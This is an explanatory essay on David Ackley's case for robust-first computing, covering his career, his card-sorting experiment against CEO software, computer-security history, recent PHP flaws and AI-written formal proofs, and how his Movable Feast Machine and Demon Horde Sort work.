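# David Ackley's video essays on robust-first computing and AI safety

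## Who David Ackley is and where he makes his case

David H. Ackley is an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of New Mexico. He argues that engineers have spent about seventy years making computers correct and efficient, and that this has left them fragile and nearly impossible to keep secure. He wants designers to put robustness first, then correctness, then efficiency. He calls this robust-first computing. He makes his case mostly in YouTube videos and short papers, but also in a podcast and one work of fiction. He had worked out its main points by 2013, well before the current AI boom.

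### From neural networks to tiles

Ackley took degrees in applied mathematics at Tufts and computer science at Carnegie Mellon. Between 1984 and 1986 he worked with Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski on the Boltzmann machine, an early neural network whose units turn on or off at random, each with a probability that depends on the units it connects to. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network, left to run freely, produces patterns about as often as they occur in the data. Ackley is described as a co-inventor because he is an author of the 1985 paper on the machine's learning algorithm. But on his university web page he credits the key ideas to Hinton and Sejnowski, and says his own share was mostly programming simulators, gathering data and writing text. He also suggested the term "bias" for the negative of a unit's threshold.

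Ackley's 1987 dissertation contained a test problem for optimisation programs, now known as the Ackley function, which has many variants. From 1989 he worked on artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in software and other artificial systems. He and the computer scientist Michael Littman built a simulated world whose creatures inherited "feelings", signals that marked experiences as good or bad, and learned from them during their lives. Combining evolution with learning helped in the long run, but it also led to what Ackley calls perversities, including cannibalism and prey that loved their predators.

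His security work bears most directly on the later argument. From 1995 to 2006 Ackley and Stephanie Forrest, a colleague at New Mexico, borrowed ideas from biology to protect computers. An attack that works on one computer works on all identical ones, so Forrest, Ackley and their students deliberately made copies of the same software differ. Forrest and Ackley proposed randomising programs in this way in a 1997 paper with Anil Somayaji. In a 2003 paper with Elena Gabriela Barrantes and others, they randomised the machine's instruction set itself, to stop an attacker's injected code from running properly. Each change reduced efficiency a little, and Ackley recalls that this made the idea hard to sell. Operating systems now routinely shuffle their memory layouts. So he has already seen computing trade some speed for safety once, though that didn't require abandoning the basic design of ordinary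 computers.

The more radical project, the Movable Feast Machine, began in 2009. It is a simulated grid computer in which small units called atoms interact locally and at irregular times. A 2011 paper with Daniel Cannon won a prize for "Most Outrageous Opinion" at a workshop on operating systems, and in 2016 another paper was among the winners of a competition for speculative ideas at AAAI, a major AI conference. Ackley became emeritus in August 2018. He now leads the T2 Tile Project, which builds small physical computers that join edge to edge into a machine with no central processor. In *Life and Computation*, a later essay on a classic artificial-life dispute, he lists both the university and the Living Computation Foundation as affiliations.

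Ackley trained in machine learning in the 1980s. Since 2009, his research has been about how to build computers, and only occasionally about the AI models that run on them.

### The design he wants to replace

Nearly every computer follows a plan that the mathematician John von Neumann described in a 1945 report on the EDVAC computer. One central processor carries out instructions one after another. A separate memory holds both the data and the instructions, and the processor can reach any location in it directly, which is why engineers call it random-access memory, or RAM. Phones and laptops now have several processor cores, but the cores still share one memory. *Why we might transform computers into "tiles"* (Hurst, 2021), an article based on an interview, reports Ackley's view that the design was originally a stopgap.

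The plan depends on hardware determinism, the guarantee that hardware carries out every logical step flawlessly, so that software never has to expect errors. A program that stores a number and reads it back a second later does not check whether the number has changed, because its author could assume it had not. In *The Path to Best Effort* (2018), a mock history he wrote under the pseudonym Vaughn Joy Mannon, Ackley describes this as a bargain in which hardware supplies reliability and software supplies whatever people want from the machine. That left programmers with two goals, getting the right answer and getting it fast. He calls the result CEO software, for "correctness and efficiency only".

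In his 2016 prize paper, *Indefinite Scalability for Living Computation*, Ackley writes that a deterministic computer will produce the same outputs whenever it runs the same program on the same inputs. He grants that this guarantee makes programming much easier, but objects that it limits how large a machine can grow and encourages fragile software. He proposes best-effort computing instead, in which the hardware may fail and the software keeps improving its result without guaranteeing a perfect one, perhaps by checking its work when it has spare time.

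Determinism is one of four assumptions of traditional computing that Ackley lists in the abstract of a seminar at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems. The other three are that computers are synchronous (their parts keep to a common clock), centralised, and bounded in size. He holds that the four support one another and so are hard to change one at a time, which is why he wants a new architecture rather than a patch to the old one. It also makes his proposal hard to test, since nobody can try one part of it alone.

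Ackley also repeatedly uses the term "locality" for the rule that each part of a machine reads and changes only its near neighbours. This rules out RAM, where any instruction may access any address. He calls a design "indefinitely scalable" if it can be extended without limit by adding parts, with no redesign. Locality makes this plausible, because a part that deals only with its neighbours is unaffected by how many others exist further away. *Indefinite scalability for living computation* (2016) uses "indefinite scalability" for hardware and architecture, "robust-first" for software and "best-effort" for systems as a whole.

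Graceful degradation means that results worsen gradually as damage grows, instead of failing all at once. A printed photograph with a few specks is still usable, while a compressed file with a few wrong bits may not open. Ackley wants this property at every level of a computer. In *A Movable Architecture for Robust Spatial Computing*, Ackley, Cannon and Williams (2013) argue that designers should stop leaving reliability to the hardware and build robustness into each layer above it, up towards the users.

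### What he means by robustness

AI researchers usually mean something different by "robustness" than Ackley does. In his sense, a robust system carries on through faults and attacks. He writes in the statement on the 2016 paper that such a system tends to do something sensible even under stress beyond its normal limits. In machine learning, a robust model's outputs stay stable when someone perturbs its inputs. An image classifier isn't robust in this sense if pixel changes too faint for a person to notice make it mislabel an image it had labeled correctly.

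A system can have either property without the other. A classifier on flawless hardware may misread the altered picture every time, and a machine that keeps working after a third of its chips have failed may be running a model that makes the same mistake. Evidence that Ackley's computers survive damage therefore does not yet show how an AI model running on them would behave.

Ackley's own sense of the term also covers both random faults and deliberate attacks, which need separate support. In *A pretty radical take on the future of programming*, an online discussion among programmers, a reader suggested that tolerating small random errors is different from withstanding a motivated attacker who knows how the system works. Ackley replied that he cannot offer the traditional logical proofs of security, since those presume deterministic execution, and that he relies on statistical reasoning for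 program behaviour in general. His answer is candid, but statistics about random faults provide little evidence about how a system will withstand an attacker who chooses the fault.

### The videos and the podcast

Ackley lectured on the subject before the first of his well-known videos. *Robustness in computer science*, his slides for a June 2011 summer school at the Santa Fe Institute, includes the line "Our computers are fragile by design". The slides compare traditional computing with a list of robustness principles, including redundancy, feedback control and "sloppiness".

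"Robust-first computing: Demon Horde Sort" (January 2013) shows a sorting method on the simulated grid, in which items of data drift from right to left while large values sink and small ones rise. DonHopkins, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, likens the method to a "sorting gas". According to Mannon, the sort in the video recovers from random bit errors and from a simulated power cut across two-thirds of the grid.

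Ackley's essay "Beyond Efficiency" appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals, in October 2013. In it he coined the phrase "CEO software" and based his argument on a card-sorting experiment with unreliable comparisons. An undated video, "Robust-first computing: Beyond efficiency", covers the same ground. According to its YouTube description, reproduced in HN Theater's *Hacker News Comments on Robust-first computing*, the video is a high-level introduction with a sorting demo. People still discuss and cite the three-page essay. Future of Coding devoted a podcast episode to it, *Beyond Efficiency by Dave Ackley* (2024), and *Trust, but Verify* (2026), a paper on best-effort supercomputing for digital evolution, cites it.

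In "Robust-first computing: Announcing ULAM at ECAL 2015", Ackley presented ULAM, a programming language for the Movable Feast Machine, and explained why he thinks highly parallel hardware needs this kind of design. In a 2016 talk, also on YouTube, he turned to society and introduced the "microcomputome", his name for the computers a person carries. He argues, by analogy with the microbes that live in and on the body, that these computers should serve only that person and that law and custom should treat them as part of the person. An overview of the project from 2008 to 2018 lasts eight minutes, plus six minutes of questions.

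After Ackley retired, his videos covered his hardware work. A physicist who had watched the channel for several years noted in a 2019 blog post, *Dave Ackley's T2-Tile Project, First Thoughts*, that Ackley had started building real machines. The T2 Tile Project videos include an introduction and many progress updates, one of which shows a self-copying digital "cell". Alongside these videos, he began a lecture series in 2020, "Introduction to Classical Hyperspace", to set out a view of human thinking he sums up as "We are coders".

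The "theory of everything" video came out in 2023, and that November Littman interviewed him about it for their podcast. The episode description has Littman praising him for finally doing some theory. (The whole description of a June 2020 episode reads "Dave hates theory. Michael disagrees.")

That podcast, *Computing Up*, has run since 2017, and its most recent episode is from November 2025. AI is a regular subject. Play Podcasts' *Computing Up* listing includes these conversations:

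- August 2020: safety and fairness in machine learning, with Emma Brunskill and Philip Thomas
- October 2020: the reward function and its consequences for AI and society, with no guest
- April 2022: existential risks and opportunities of AI, with the AI researcher Andrew Critch
- May 2022: large language models, and how scared of them people should be, with Ellie Pavlick
- June 2023: "Busy Busy / Let's Blame AI", with no guest
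- September 2023: AI risks and the messiness of deep learning, with Jonathan Frankle
- October 2023: alignment and existential risk, among much else, with Oren Etzioni
- July 2025: efficiency, resilience and robustness, with the theorist Moshe Vardi, recorded in August 2024

The descriptions give topics and seldom positions, so a guest's presence is no guide to what Ackley himself thinks.

Very little of Ackley's argument about AI can be attributed to the videos. Their titles and descriptions concern sorting, programming languages, tiles, artificial life and cognition, and no known title from 2023 to 2026 mentions AI. His explicit discussion of AI is in the podcast. His papers give the general premise, most plainly in the 2016 statement, where he calls the lack of robustness a growing risk as people give machines more real-world responsibilities. The 2018 fiction includes one brief passage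 about a "super genius AI".

### A history written from 2039

*The Path to Best Effort* needs separate handling because it is a story presented as a research paper. It has an abstract, numbered sections, graphs and 77 references, and its stated venue is a conference in Albuquerque in August 2039. The narrator looks back over the "First Computing Century" and wonders how anybody could stand to compute that way. In the story, attackers turn hacked driverless cars on a football crowd in 2025, and hacked electricity meters help set off a one-day world war in April 2026. Best-effort computing then wins the public over through a children's toy.

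According to a notice on the first page, the document is speculative fiction and everything in it dated 2019 or later is made up. Real and invented material appear side by side, sometimes in the same paragraph. The 2013 papers, the Demon Horde Sort video and the T2 tile are real, but the performance figure that Mannon gives for the tile, 6.5 "AERs", is invented. An AER is the average number of events per site per second, a measure that Ackley proposed in a 2013 paper. The figure comes from a conference report dated January 2020, a year and a half after he published the story, so it is not a real test result.

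Even the genuine references need checking, since the bibliography dates von Neumann's lecture on the theory of automata to 1941, ten years before its publication. The narrator, Mannon, is also more certain than Ackley is under his own name. Mannon says hardware determinism makes computer security "impossible". In the 2016 statement, Ackley wrote "all but impossible" and blamed the software that determinism encourages.

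## Why he says efficient, centralised computers are fragile and insecure

Ackley argues that efficiency makes computers fragile, and that fragility makes them insecure. Efficient software does nothing twice, so it has no spare copy or second check to stop a small error from having a large effect. An ordinary computer also keeps everything in one shared memory, including the software that guards it, so an attacker who causes the right error can take over the whole machine.

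### How efficiency removes redundancy

Redundancy means storing or doing something more often than the task needs, and computer hardware is full of it. In his 2011 slides, Ackley compares digital circuits with the analog computers they replaced. An analog machine could do complex mathematics with two amplifiers, while a digital one needs dozens just to add one to a number, because every bit gets its own amplifier to suppress noise. This redundancy makes the hardware reliable. Programmers, by contrast, cut out whatever looked like repetition. Ackley calls this combination of redundant hardware and pared-down software a "Faustian Bargain".

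*Beyond efficiency* (Ackley, 2013) explains how techniques that make computers efficient also let errors spread. Programs store intermediate results to avoid recomputing them, but reusing a wrong result spreads the mistake. Programs also share memory, so one program's error can reach another. In a fully optimised system, a single fault could corrupt the machine's behaviour indefinitely. Ackley accepts that a random fault is unlikely to do that, but an attacker can look for one that would.

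Ordinary computers have some internal protection, because the processor checks each program's memory accesses against tables that keep programs apart. But the operating system sets up those tables, and it is software in the same memory, so a bug there can remove the protection from every program at once. On his slides, Ackley says that "anything" can happen after an error in such a machine.

Engineers add redundancy where failure is expensive. A host of the Future of Coding podcast gave examples including RAID, which spreads data over several disks, usually so that it survives the loss of one, and Byzantine fault tolerance, which lets a group of computers agree even when some send false messages. Ackley grants in the essay that data centres have benefited from these techniques, but says they rarely reach the mass market. He also quotes fault-tolerance researchers who called their own habit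 of optimising for the fault-free case "increasingly misguided, dangerous, and even futile".

### The beliefs behind CEO software

In the 2018 story, Mannon describes CEO thinking as a set of beliefs that support one another:

- Correctness is all or nothing, and programmers can eventually find the "Last Bug".
- Efficiency is always good, and the only alternative to it is waste.
- Size doesn't matter, so what works for a small program will work for a large one.
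- Faults are rare and simple, and they strike at random, independently of one another.

Combining them gives further conclusions. If people can prove small programs correct, and size doesn't matter, then proof should be the goal for large programs too. If memory is perfect and efficiency is always good, a program that recomputes anything substantial is badly written. And if correctness is all or nothing, every wrong answer is equally bad, so there is no point in comparing how wrong different programs' answers are. Mannon thinks this last idea did particular harm, because it left researchers no reason to study anything short of perfection.

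The list is somewhat exaggerated. Most programmers expect to ship software with bugs, and Ackley admits in the essay that he is overstating the view for emphasis. But the point about wrong answers is fair. Computer scientists usually rank sorting methods by how many steps they take, and seldom ask how bad the result is when a step fails, which Ackley tried to measure.

### The card-sorting experiment

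Ackley sorted a shuffled deck of 52 cards with quicksort, merge sort and bubble sort. Each method picks pairs of cards and passes them to a component that reports which is higher. He made this component give a random answer on 10% of comparisons. He scored each result by adding up how far each card lay from its proper place. A perfectly sorted deck scores 0, and a reversed one scores the maximum of 1,352 (52²/2). A shuffled deck averages about 900.

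Over 1,000 decks, bubble sort made much smaller errors on average than the other two algorithms. Ackley plotted the averages on a scale from 0 to 300 but didn't print their values. He does give figures for a harder test, described below.

This win is surprising because programmers treat bubble sort as a textbook example of a bad method. It goes through the deck comparing each card with its neighbour, swaps them if they are out of order, and then starts again. Ackley estimates that it would take years to sort a billion items, which quicksort did on his laptop in under ten minutes.

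Bubble sort's slowness also protects it. A wrong answer moves a card by one place, or leaves it one place out. Bubble sort checks that part of the deck again on the next pass, and the component is right about 95% of the time (it works on 90% of comparisons and answers the rest at random, getting about half of those right by luck). Later passes therefore correct most mistakes, except those made near the end.

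Merge sort never rechecks a comparison. It splits the deck, sorts each half, and combines the halves by repeatedly taking the lower of the two front cards. If one half starts with a 2 and the other with a queen, and the component wrongly ranks the queen lower, the queen goes out first and stays ahead of every lower card left in the other half. Quicksort has a similar weakness. It divides the cards into those above and those below a chosen card and then sorts each group separately, so a card put in the wrong group stays there.

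Ackley points out that nobody designed bubble sort to be robust, whereas his own Demon Horde Sort uses short, local moves deliberately. The experiment also tests only one kind of failure. The loop counters, the swaps and the memory holding the cards all work perfectly. The 10% failure rate is also far higher than that of any usable processor. The experiment is good evidence that efficiency and robustness can conflict, but it can't show how often they conflict in a web browser or an operating system.

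### Repeating each comparison

The obvious fix is to keep merge sort, make each comparison seven times and go with the majority. Mannon has an imaginary defender of CEO software propose exactly this. A majority of seven is wrong only if at least four answers are wrong. If each answer is wrong with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of a wrong majority is

P = 35q⁴(1−q)³ + 21q⁵(1−q)² + 7q⁶(1−q) + q⁷

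If a failed comparison always gives the wrong answer, q is 0.1 and the majority is right about 99.7% of the time. If it gives a random answer, as in Ackley's experiment, q is 0.05 and the majority is right about 99.98% of the time.

Merge sort needs at most 249 comparisons to sort 52 cards, or 1,743 if each is made seven times. With that repetition, only about one deck in twenty would have any comparison come out wrong if failed comparisons gave random answers, but about half would if they always gave the wrong answer.

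Whether merge sort with voting needs more comparisons than bubble sort depends on the version of bubble sort. *Why everybody misremembered bubble sort??* recounts how people disagree about what counts as bubble sort. A version that skips the cards already in their final places needs 1,326 comparisons, while one that goes through the whole deck every time needs up to about 2,600. Ackley describes his as "totally unoptimized", which suggests the longer version. In that case, merge sort with voting needs fewer comparisons and is still very accurate. Its advantage grows with the length of the list. For 1,000 items, it needs at most 62,839 comparisons, against 499,500 for the bubble sort that skips items already in place.

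Ackley had tried something similar. He reports in the essay that repeating each comparison six times made quicksort and merge sort competitive with bubble sort, but he calls this a "cheap hack" that suits one situation. He objects that voting depends on independent errors, so it can't correct a comparison that gives the same wrong answer every time.

The mathematics of voting has always relied on that assumption. Ackley goes through von Neumann's 1952 method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts, which triples each signal and takes the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability η, and the part that counts the votes fails with probability ε, the output is more reliable than the input whenever

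ε + 3η² < η

For example, if 5% of copies are wrong and the vote counter fails 1% of the time, the error falls from 5% to at most 1.75%. The η² comes from multiplying the chances of two separate failures, which is valid only if one failure doesn't make the other more likely.

So Ackley ran a second test in which the component also got stuck, repeating its previous answer half the time. Bubble sort's error rose to nearly 90, which is less than two places per card. Quicksort's exceeded 550 and merge sort's exceeded 650. Voting with six repeats reduced both a good deal, but they were still above 250, far higher than bubble sort's.

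The repeats follow one another immediately, so a stuck answer from the previous pair of cards can decide the vote. By a rough calculation, the stuck answer lasts through the first four of seven repeats, a majority, one time in sixteen, and it is wrong for the new pair about half the time. That alone makes about 3% of votes wrong, compared with 0.02% when the errors are independent. Bubble sort in effect spaces out its repeats, with many other comparisons in between.

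An engineer who knew about the sticking could space out merge sort's repeats as well. Mannon answers that designers won't know in advance how their hardware will fail, so software that needs a description of the faults first is no use. This demand for caution is reasonable, but bubble sort doesn't meet it either, because it depends on most faults being temporary. If the component always gave the reverse of the right answer, bubble sort would put the deck in perfect backward order and score the full 1,352.

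The defender of CEO software also says that hardware rarely fails. That is true of one phone, but Ackley replies in his 2016 paper that small risks add up as machines grow. If one unit makes an undetected error every billion hours, a machine with a million units makes one about every six weeks.

### Leverage and the history of computer security

"Leverage" is Mannon's term for a design in which a tiny difference can have an enormous effect. In his account, software's complexity creates the vulnerabilities, and leverage makes them so damaging. Password managers are one of his examples. Suppose someone has ten passwords, each with a 1% chance of theft. Putting them all behind one master password that also has a 1% chance of theft leaves the expected loss unchanged, at a tenth of a password. But now there is a 1% chance of losing all ten at once. (In practice a manager also lets people choose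 stronger passwords, which lowers the risk.)

*Real artificial life* (Ackley, 2000) had already given a nonfictional history of computer security. It begins with Colossus, the codebreaking computer at Bletchley Park in 1944, which had no internal security and needed none because it stood inside a top-secret site. Timesharing then let many people use one machine through terminals. Locked doors were no longer enough, so designers added user accounts, passwords and a privileged mode for administrators. Mannon adds that ultimately a single changeable bit in one register kept users away from the rest of the machine.

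The IBM personal computer of 1981 was meant for one person, and it dropped these protections. Viruses soon spread on floppy disks. Then millions of these machines were connected to the internet, and in 1999 over 80,000 computers were reported infected with the Melissa virus in under two weeks. Mannon stresses that companies also lost a means of control, because they could unplug a misbehaving machine or punish an employee but had no such power over a stranger in another country. At each stage engineers fixed the holes they found and hoped to reach the Last Bug.

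This history shows that designers added connections faster than protection, but not that determinism was the cause. In 2000 Ackley himself gave an economic reason for the PC's lack of defences, saying that nobody would have paid to protect it against viruses that hardly existed yet.

In the 2016 paper, Ackley calls determinism "a perpetual computer security nightmare", partly because it makes a computer predictable to attackers by default. Mannon extends the point to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out secrets from a computer's timing or power use. Engineers can add random noise, but an attacker who can repeat the measurement a hundred times can reduce that noise tenfold by averaging the results. Software whose parts moved around as they ran would be harder to measure, and harder to hijack by joining pieces of its own code.

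These are good reasons to think unpredictability helps a defender, but they don't establish Mannon's claim that determinism makes security impossible. Ordinary computers can already shuffle their memory layouts. Ackley is more modest in the 2016 paper, where he compares the security benefits of robust computing to those of sanitation for public health and says they are no "silver bullet".

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

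Two recent flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, give some support to his argument. PHP's maintainers released fixes for the flaws, which researchers call PHP2Shell, on 21 October 2026, after details leaked. *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that they scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity and let attackers run code on a server without logging in.

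Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade. Researchers had found several bugs in 2024, but nobody could exploit them at the time, so the maintainers did not fix them. Then a team at the security company Calif built working attacks with help from AI. In *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, Ferreira (2026) blames long-standing technical debt, meaning repairs that developers keep putting off.

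This is leverage as Mannon describes it, with apparently harmless bugs in one shared component exposing most of the web. The Last Bug was not among them either. A month later, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, described another flaw that reopened the same route. It arises if something interrupts PHP while it is overwriting a visitor's session data. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes one of the October flaws as corrupting memory when PHP runs out of it. Both flaws fit Ackley's complaint that programmers don't plan properly for steps that fail.

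The damage was smaller than many had feared. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* sums up the position in late October, and by December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted. But some individual attacks were serious. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes a suspected China-linked attacker who gained full control of 25 servers.

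Preventing this didn't require a new kind of computer. PHP's developers wrote its interpreter in C, which lets a program write to memory it shouldn't touch. Memory-safe languages such as Rust block most such errors on ordinary deterministic hardware, and the maintainers could have fixed the known bugs in 2024. The episode is therefore weak evidence against determinism, though it strongly supports Ackley's points about leverage and the Last Bug.

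### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

News that counts against Ackley came the day after the PHP fixes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, with a computer checking each step of the proof. It used to be extremely slow. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof, or about 1.5 million per library (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). It also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

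The proofs concern 239 small test programs that call functions in the libraries. Developers normally use such programs for fuzzing, which means feeding them huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing can only sample the possible inputs, while the proofs cover every input under 64 MB. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs guarantee that the programs exit normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). They also apply to the compiled code, which is what a processor runs.

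Mannon ridicules the idea that proof could spread from small programs to large ones, and says that useful software almost never needs to be strictly correct. But this all-or-nothing picture of correctness leaves out a practical middle way. Claude proved that the libraries avoid one dangerous class of failure, which includes memory errors like those in PHP, without having to prove the libraries strictly correct.

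The guarantee is still narrow. A library can give a wrong answer without crashing, and the proofs don't cover functions that the test programs never reach. They apply to single-threaded programs on a model of Linux and the RISC-V processor design, but most servers use other processors. The proofs also don't help against stolen passwords.

They also assume that the hardware follows its specification exactly. Ackley can fairly object that real hardware sometimes doesn't. In the Rowhammer attack, which Mannon cites, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, and a proof about the software can't rule that out. But the dependence on determinism is a problem for Ackley too, because if hardware may fail in any way at all, nobody can prove that a program running on it will never crash. Giving up determinism would therefore mean giving up a defence that AI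 has just made practical for real software.

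## How a computer without a centre would work

Ackley is willing to give up formal proofs of this kind because he expects hardware determinism to fail anyway once a machine is large enough. Instead of deterministic hardware, he wants a grid of small identical computers that share no memory or clock and run software that repairs itself as parts fail. He has built some of the hardware, but his main demonstrations are simulations. The best outside measurements of best-effort computing come from ordinary supercomputers and a commercial AI chip.

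### Why determinism runs out

In the 2016 paper, Ackley writes that deterministic hardware is also supposed to crash the whole machine immediately if it can't carry out a step correctly. Very occasionally, a real component fails without causing a crash, and an error reaches the software. Engineers can make the parts reliable enough for a computation of known size, but not for a machine that keeps growing.

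Suppose a machine has a million units, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in any given hour, independently of the rest. The chance of an hour with no failure anywhere is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%

The chance of running for a whole day without a failure is about 4 in 100 billion. If the units were ten times as reliable, the chance of running for an hour without a failure would rise to about 90%, but for a machine with ten million of them it would be back at 37%.

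Supercomputer operators already deal with this. Moreno and Ofria (2022) describe the usual remedy, checkpointing, in *Best-Effort Communication Improves Performance and Scales Robustly on Conventional Hardware*. The system regularly saves its state and goes back to the last good copy after a fault. On a large enough machine, recovery could take longer than the average time between failures. *Trust, but Verify* reports that some systems have faults as often as daily, and that checkpoints for some of the largest jobs take up around 100 petabytes of disk. Keeping a machine deterministic therefore takes a lot of time and storage well before it becomes impossible. Checkpoints also do nothing about undetected errors, which worry Ackley most.

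In *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, Gács constructed a row of simple cells that can carry out arbitrarily large computations reliably, even though each cell has a constant chance of error at every step. Reliable computation can therefore scale without flawless hardware, at least in theory. This supports Ackley's choice of a grid of simple cells, but it weakens the case for accepting unreliable answers as well as unreliable parts.

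### Designing for any size

Ackley applies indefinite scalability strictly. The builders may run out of money, land or electricity, but the design must never run out of addresses or rely on a central clock. Light travels only about 10 centimetres between ticks of a 3 GHz clock, so one clock can't synchronise a machine the size of a city.

Even the internet fails this standard, because its newer addressing system has a finite number of addresses, about 10³⁸. Ackley knows that nobody will ever use them all, but he rules out any appeal to what is enough in practice. His better argument is that globally unique names cause trouble well before they run out, because somebody has to assign them and look them up, and attackers can fake them.

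His 2011 slides add rules besides locality. Parts locate one another by relative position, such as "two sites to the left", because there are no global coordinates. The machine must work while people are still building it. Ackley adds that a design can't assume the whole machine will ever start up or reset at once. This leaves open how anyone would switch off software that repairs itself.

Programmers would lose fast long-distance communication, as well as shared memory, a common clock and guaranteed answers, according to *Pursue robust indefinite scalability with the Movable Feast Machine*, High Scalability's summary of the 2011 paper and talk. In a network where every step doubles the number of machines within reach, a message can get to any of a million machines in about 20 steps. On a square grid of a million tiles, a message needs nearly 2,000 steps to travel between opposite corners.

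### One event in the Movable Feast Machine

The Movable Feast Machine is a kind of cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to rules about their neighbours. In the classic kind, all the cells change together. Here they change at random moments, and each tile looks after its own patch of the grid. A tile is itself a small conventional computer, and every tile runs the same control program. It repeats this cycle:

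1. The tile picks one of its sites at random.
2. If the neighbourhood of that site extends into another tile, the two tiles lock the shared sites, so that they can't both change them at once.
3. The tile checks what type of atom is at the site and runs the function for that type.
4. The function reads the surrounding sites, known as the event window, and may move, copy, change or delete the atoms there.
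5. The tile passes any changes across the border, releases the lock and picks another site.

A classic cellular automaton has a table with an entry for every possible neighbourhood. The Movable Feast Machine uses ordinary program code instead, because an event window contains thousands of bits and a table for even 1,000 bits would need about 10³⁰¹ entries. That code is deterministic, but Ackley argues that this is compatible with his approach because the determinism lasts for only one event and affects only one small window. Anything around an atom may change before its next event, so its code can't rely on the surroundings staying the same.

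His shortest example is an atom called Fork Bomb. Its single instruction copies it onto a random adjacent site, regardless of what is there, so one of them could eventually overwrite the whole grid. Useful programs need some way to limit their numbers without a central count. Ackley showed one on his 2011 slides, using an atom called DReg (for "dynamic regulator") and a second type called Stem, which simply wanders about. At each event, a DReg looks at one random neighbouring site:

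- If the site is empty, it creates another DReg there with probability 1/1,000. Failing that, it creates a Stem with probability 1/200.
- If the site contains a DReg, it deletes it with probability 1/10.
- If the site contains anything else, it deletes that with probability 1/100.

The DReg then moves on. Let e, d and s be the fractions of sites that are empty, hold a DReg and hold a Stem. If the atoms mix evenly, the populations settle where creation balances deletion:

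e/1,000 = d/10 and e/200 ≈ s/100

That gives d = e/100 and s ≈ e/2. Since the three fractions add up to 1, about 66% of sites end up empty, 33% hold a Stem and less than 1% hold a DReg. If a fault destroys half the atoms, creation outpaces deletion until the balance returns, provided some DRegs survive. The scheme is crude, because in a grid that also contained data, the last rule would delete some of it.

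### How Demon Horde Sort works

Demon Horde Sort combines this population control with useful work. Emitters at the right-hand edge of the grid release Data atoms, each carrying a random 32-bit number. Atoms called Sorters move the Data to the left, where absorbers take them out. Each Sorter keeps a copy of the last number it moved, and tries to move the next one down if it is larger and up if it is smaller. For example, a Sorter that has just moved a 40 will try to move a 70 left and down. If it then meets a 15, it will try to move that left and up.

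The Sorter carries a copy of a number, so it can compare two numbers that were never near each other. DRegs keep the number of Sorters roughly steady, and they work so much more slowly than the Sorters that a programmer can mostly ignore them.

The result is never exact. The number of rows limits how finely the grid can sort, so with 64 rows even a perfect run could divide the numbers into only 64 bands, each covering about 67 million possible values. A longer, narrower grid generally sorts better. In the 2016 paper, Ackley says that correctness "really isn't an option" here, because the numbers arrive unpredictably and nobody can say what the largest one is at a given moment. That is true of an endless stream, but most programmers sort finite lists, which have one right order, and the demonstration doesn't cover that case.

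The design also helps explain why the sort can recover from the bit errors and the power cut in the 2013 video. If an error corrupts the number stored in a Sorter, it may spoil the next comparison, but the Sorter then replaces the bad copy. If part of the grid goes dead and comes back, the emitters keep supplying Data and the surviving DRegs help restore the Sorters. An error in a Data atom would matter more for a bank's records, because Ackley describes no second copy of the number. The Sorters will carry the corrupted number to the place where it now belongs, and nothing will restore the original.

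### A switch that regrows, and digital cells

The same limit applies to a more elaborate machine in the 2016 paper, a switch that routes packets of data to four ports. It starts as a single atom, which grows into a box with walls and ports. A grid of routing atoms forms inside the box. Each routing atom detects nearby ports and shares this information with the others, producing gradients that guide each packet to its port.

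Ackley measures time in average events per site. The switch had finished building itself by 1,000 and was running smoothly by 2,000. At 2,500 he reset three of the four simulated tiles beneath it. An ordinary program would fail if it lost three-quarters of its memory, but by 3,000 the switch's structure had almost grown back. Ackley doesn't report how many packets the switch lost, however, and it did not put packets back in order.

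Machines that grow and move also need boundaries, or they will run into one another. Ackley and colleagues had already simulated "membrane" rings that separate regions of the grid, and self-repairing wire. By 2018 this work had led to a series of digital cells, which Ackley describes on his web page. Their membranes control what passes in and out, and he wants the cells to grow, move, split and merge. The bibliography page *David H. Ackley* lists a 2019 paper called "Building a survivable protocell for a corrosive digital environment".

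### What Ackley has built

Ackley has produced two programming languages for the machine. He developed ulam with Elena S. Ackley, and they published papers on it in 2015 and 2016. An ulam program looks much like ordinary object-oriented code and describes what one atom does in one event. SPLAT, which stands for "Spatial Programming Language, ASCII Text", followed in 2018 and lets programmers work with spatial patterns of atoms. Ackley used SPLAT for the cell membranes.

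The T2 tiles run the machine on real hardware. A participant in the programmers' discussion *A pretty radical take on the future of programming* said that each tile holds 60 by 40 sites, and that each site updates about 20 times a second and costs about five cents in parts. By those figures, a tile costs about $120 in parts and handles about 48,000 events a second. The switch healed in 500 events per site, which would take about 25 seconds at that speed. Critics of the 2011 paper had already said that the hardware would cost too much for the computing it delivered, and these figures don't refute them.

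Self-copying is the most ambitious result so far. Ackley presented "A robust programmable replicator for an indefinitely scalable machine" at the 2023 Conference on Artificial Life. In his plan, copying provides spares in case of damage and lets software spread to new tiles as people attach them. A replicator is an important step towards that, but it doesn't yet give people a reason to buy such a computer.

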